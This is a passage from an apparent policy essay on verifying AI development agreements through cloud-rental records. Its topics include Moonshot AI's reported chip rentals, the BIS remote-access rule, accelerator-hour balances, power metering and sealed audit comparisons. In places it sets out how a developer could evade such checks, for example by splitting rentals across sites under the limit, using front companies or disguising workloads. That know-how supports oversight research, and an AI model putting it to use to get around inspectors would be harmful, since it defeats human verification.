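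Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, also reportedly trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. The most varied reports concern Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. They are Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* and Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026).

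| Place | What Moonshot reportedly did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Used advanced servers, probably to train models | A White House official's statement in July 2026 |
| Europe | Discussed renting groups of 8,000 or more chips | Unnamed sources, none of whom knew of a completed deal |
| Indonesia | Dropped a $150 million deal in November 2026 | A press report |
| Qingyang, China | Signed a deal to rent 32 servers | Loan documents, which Moonshot disputes |

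The evidence on the Qingyang deal is the closest to what inspectors used in Iraq. According to the documents, the servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that presents itself online as a drone distributor. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from a Beijing bank to pay for them, and offered the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. The bank therefore had a reason to keep a record of the rental, just as other banks had a reason to keep records of Iraq's letters of credit.

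Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. A bank's file alone cannot settle this, because any borrower can get a loan more easily if it appears to have a well-known customer. Nobody has shown that Lingmeixin invented the contract, but inspectors would want to see payments from Moonshot or logs of Moonshot staff using the servers. Stan reports that the records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment, so inspectors should copy a record before they ask anyone about it.

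The deal was also small. At the usual eight chips per server, 32 servers would hold 256 chips, far fewer than a large training run needs. But the rent was 432 million yuan, which Bloomberg estimated at 350 per cent more than the going rate in the United States. One source said that in the European talks Moonshot might have had to pay 30 to 50 per cent more up front than a non-Chinese customer, because the cloud companies and their lenders feared a future ban. An inspector who saw such a high rent or deposit in a contract would have good reason to ask who the customer was.

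### Rules on customers and remote access

In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach in its November 2026 rule, which regulates the supply of chips to foreign data centres. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

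Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and a data centre that starts serving such customers after buying the chips needs a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one.

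Inspectors benefit mainly because someone has to keep track of a data centre's customers after the sale. But the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their work over a network. A company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000 without any data centre exceeding the limit. It could not easily train one very large model that way, but it could run many small experiments.

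BIS also claims that the rule changed less than companies think, because its October 2023 rules already prohibited supplying chips abroad so that Chinese companies could rent them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past rentals contestable. If BIS is right, cloud companies that thought their old contracts were legal could now face penalties for them. Like Iraq's suppliers, they would then have a reason to keep quiet about their contracts.

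The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote use directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the month before, had not come to a vote by early November. Some lawmakers wanted to attach it and several other chip bills to the annual defence bill in December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

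Nvidia will no longer sell to cloud companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. To comply, a cloud company has to know which of its customers are Chinese, so the policy may lead to better records. Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's, because a company with 100,000 chips could rent 50,000 to Chinese customers.

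Other governments have asked for more information about data centres than about their customers. Malaysia's planned disclosures are one example, and Heim and colleagues note that the European Union already requires larger data centres to report their energy consumption and data traffic. These figures could help inspectors check whether a data centre was as idle as its operator claimed, but they would not identify a tenant.

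As with chip purchases, the American rules do not cover American developers that rent computing power at home, so inspectors would need a separate right to see the records of those rentals.

### A balance in accelerator-hours

The developer that rented 40,000 accelerators for 90 days could have used at most:

**40,000 × 90 × 24 = 86.4 million accelerator-hours**

Suppose it declares training runs and other work that used 60 million hours. The remaining 26.4 million hours need an explanation, but some of the chips will have been idle while engineers repaired servers, loaded data or prepared the next job. The size of the unexplained gap depends heavily on how much idle time the inspectors accept.

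| Idle time | Idle hours | Unexplained hours | Equivalent number of chips running for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 17.3 million | 9.1 million | About 4,200 |
| 25 per cent | 21.6 million | 4.8 million | About 2,200 |
| 30 per cent | 25.9 million | 0.5 million | About 220 |

The developer could have run a large secret project if idle time was 20 per cent, but only a small one if it was 30 per cent. The contract and invoices are the same in every row, so inspectors with only those documents would have to rely on the developer's own estimate of idle time. The developer could choose whatever figure accounted for the gap, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing when it claimed to have lost 705 kg of peptone.

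A usage meter would show how long the chips were idle. If it recorded 69.1 million busy hours, the chips were idle for 20 per cent of the time, and the developer would still have to explain 9.1 million of the busy hours. Some providers already measure how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues suggest that others could estimate it from power use, since a working chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

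Suppose each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle. The 40,000 chips would then draw an average of 34.4 megawatts with 20 per cent idle time and 31.6 megawatts with 30 per cent. An electricity company's meter could easily detect this difference of about 8 per cent. The inspectors would first have to measure how much power the chips use for different kinds of work, because power use is not proportional to the amount of computing. Other tenants of the data centre may also share its electricity supply. But the electricity company is independent of the developer even when the developer owns the data centre, unless the site generates its own power.

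Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits that count calculations instead of hours. Twice a year, a cloud provider would report the total for each large customer, using this formula:

**calculations = top speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips**

Utilisation here means the fraction of its top speed at which a chip works, which is usually well below 100 per cent even when the chip is never idle. If the provider could not measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure, but the choice of figure can decide the result. If 40,000 chips with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second ran for all 90 days, they would perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at 40 per cent utilisation and 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 30 per cent. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers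 to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold that falls between these two totals.

Honest figures can also differ because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a developer might therefore declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A third of the work would appear undeclared even though the developer had hidden nothing. Inspectors would avoid this problem by counting hours, because both the declaration and the meter readings would include the time spent on repeated calculations.

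Either kind of balance covers only the providers that inspectors know about. A developer could spread its work across several cloud companies and rent from some of them through a third party. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help if the developer used its own name or left the same payment details with each provider, but a well-organised front company would avoid both mistakes.

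### What the busy hours were for

Even if the hours balanced, the developer might have lied about what it used them for. Providers can often recognise a large training run without reading the customer's files, because the run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, sends data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the outside world. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that a 5 per cent error rate may still be too high. A provider that checked 1,000 honest jobs might wrongly flag 50. A customer trying to disguise its work would also be harder to classify.

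An agreement that restricted research by AI systems would be harder to verify, because chips do much the same work when an AI system writes code or plans experiments as when it answers customers' questions. Inspectors might be able to detect such research from the data centre's outside traffic. If a developer said that 10,000 chips were serving the public but hardly any requests arrived from outside the data centre, inspectors could reasonably suspect that the users were the developer's own AI systems. The developer could reply that it was processing large batches of documents for a few business customers, and the inspectors could then ask for those customers' invoices.

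To go further, inspectors would need to know something about the code or data. Providers normally cannot see either, and Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to make them look. They see more promise in confidential computing, a feature of some modern chips that can prove a particular fact about a job, such as which data a developer used to train a model, without revealing the rest. The technique was still unproven for this purpose when they wrote.

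### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers would have good reasons to object to sharing even the meter readings. A rival that saw them could tell when a company had started a large training run and roughly how big it was. Access logs contain employees' names and internet addresses, and on a shared service they may also cover people who have nothing to do with AI research. A central collection of these records would be an obvious target for spies.

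The simplest answer is to report only totals. For each large customer, the provider would give inspectors one figure per quarter, such as 69.1 million busy hours, without revealing the names, timing or details of individual jobs. The inspectors could still calculate the gap of 9.1 million hours between that total and the developer's declaration. But a developer that learned the total in advance could adjust its declaration to match, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing after UNSCOM published the figure of 17 missing tonnes.

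A sealed comparison would prevent this. The provider and the developer would each write their figures in a file and add random text, so that nobody could work out the figures by trying every likely number. Each would then give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They would reveal the figures only after both had handed over their codes, so neither could change its account to fit the other's. The comparison fails if the two companies agree on their figures beforehand, so it would be of no use when the developer is its own provider.

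The companies might also prefer to show their records to an independent auditor, who would tell the inspectors only whether the records matched. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited auditors for export controls but note that no accreditation system exists yet. Finding auditors that rival governments both trusted would be harder, since even UNSCOM had trouble reassuring states that its borrowed staff would keep the states' secrets.

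Cost seems a weaker objection, because providers already collect most of the data and few customers rent thousands of chips. The 40,000 accelerators would fill about 5,000 servers, and hourly readings from each server for 90 days would come to 10.8 million numbers, which would fit on a laptop. Investigating mismatches would cost more. Inspectors could limit that work by starting with quarterly totals and requesting hourly readings only when a gap was large enough to hide a restricted project.
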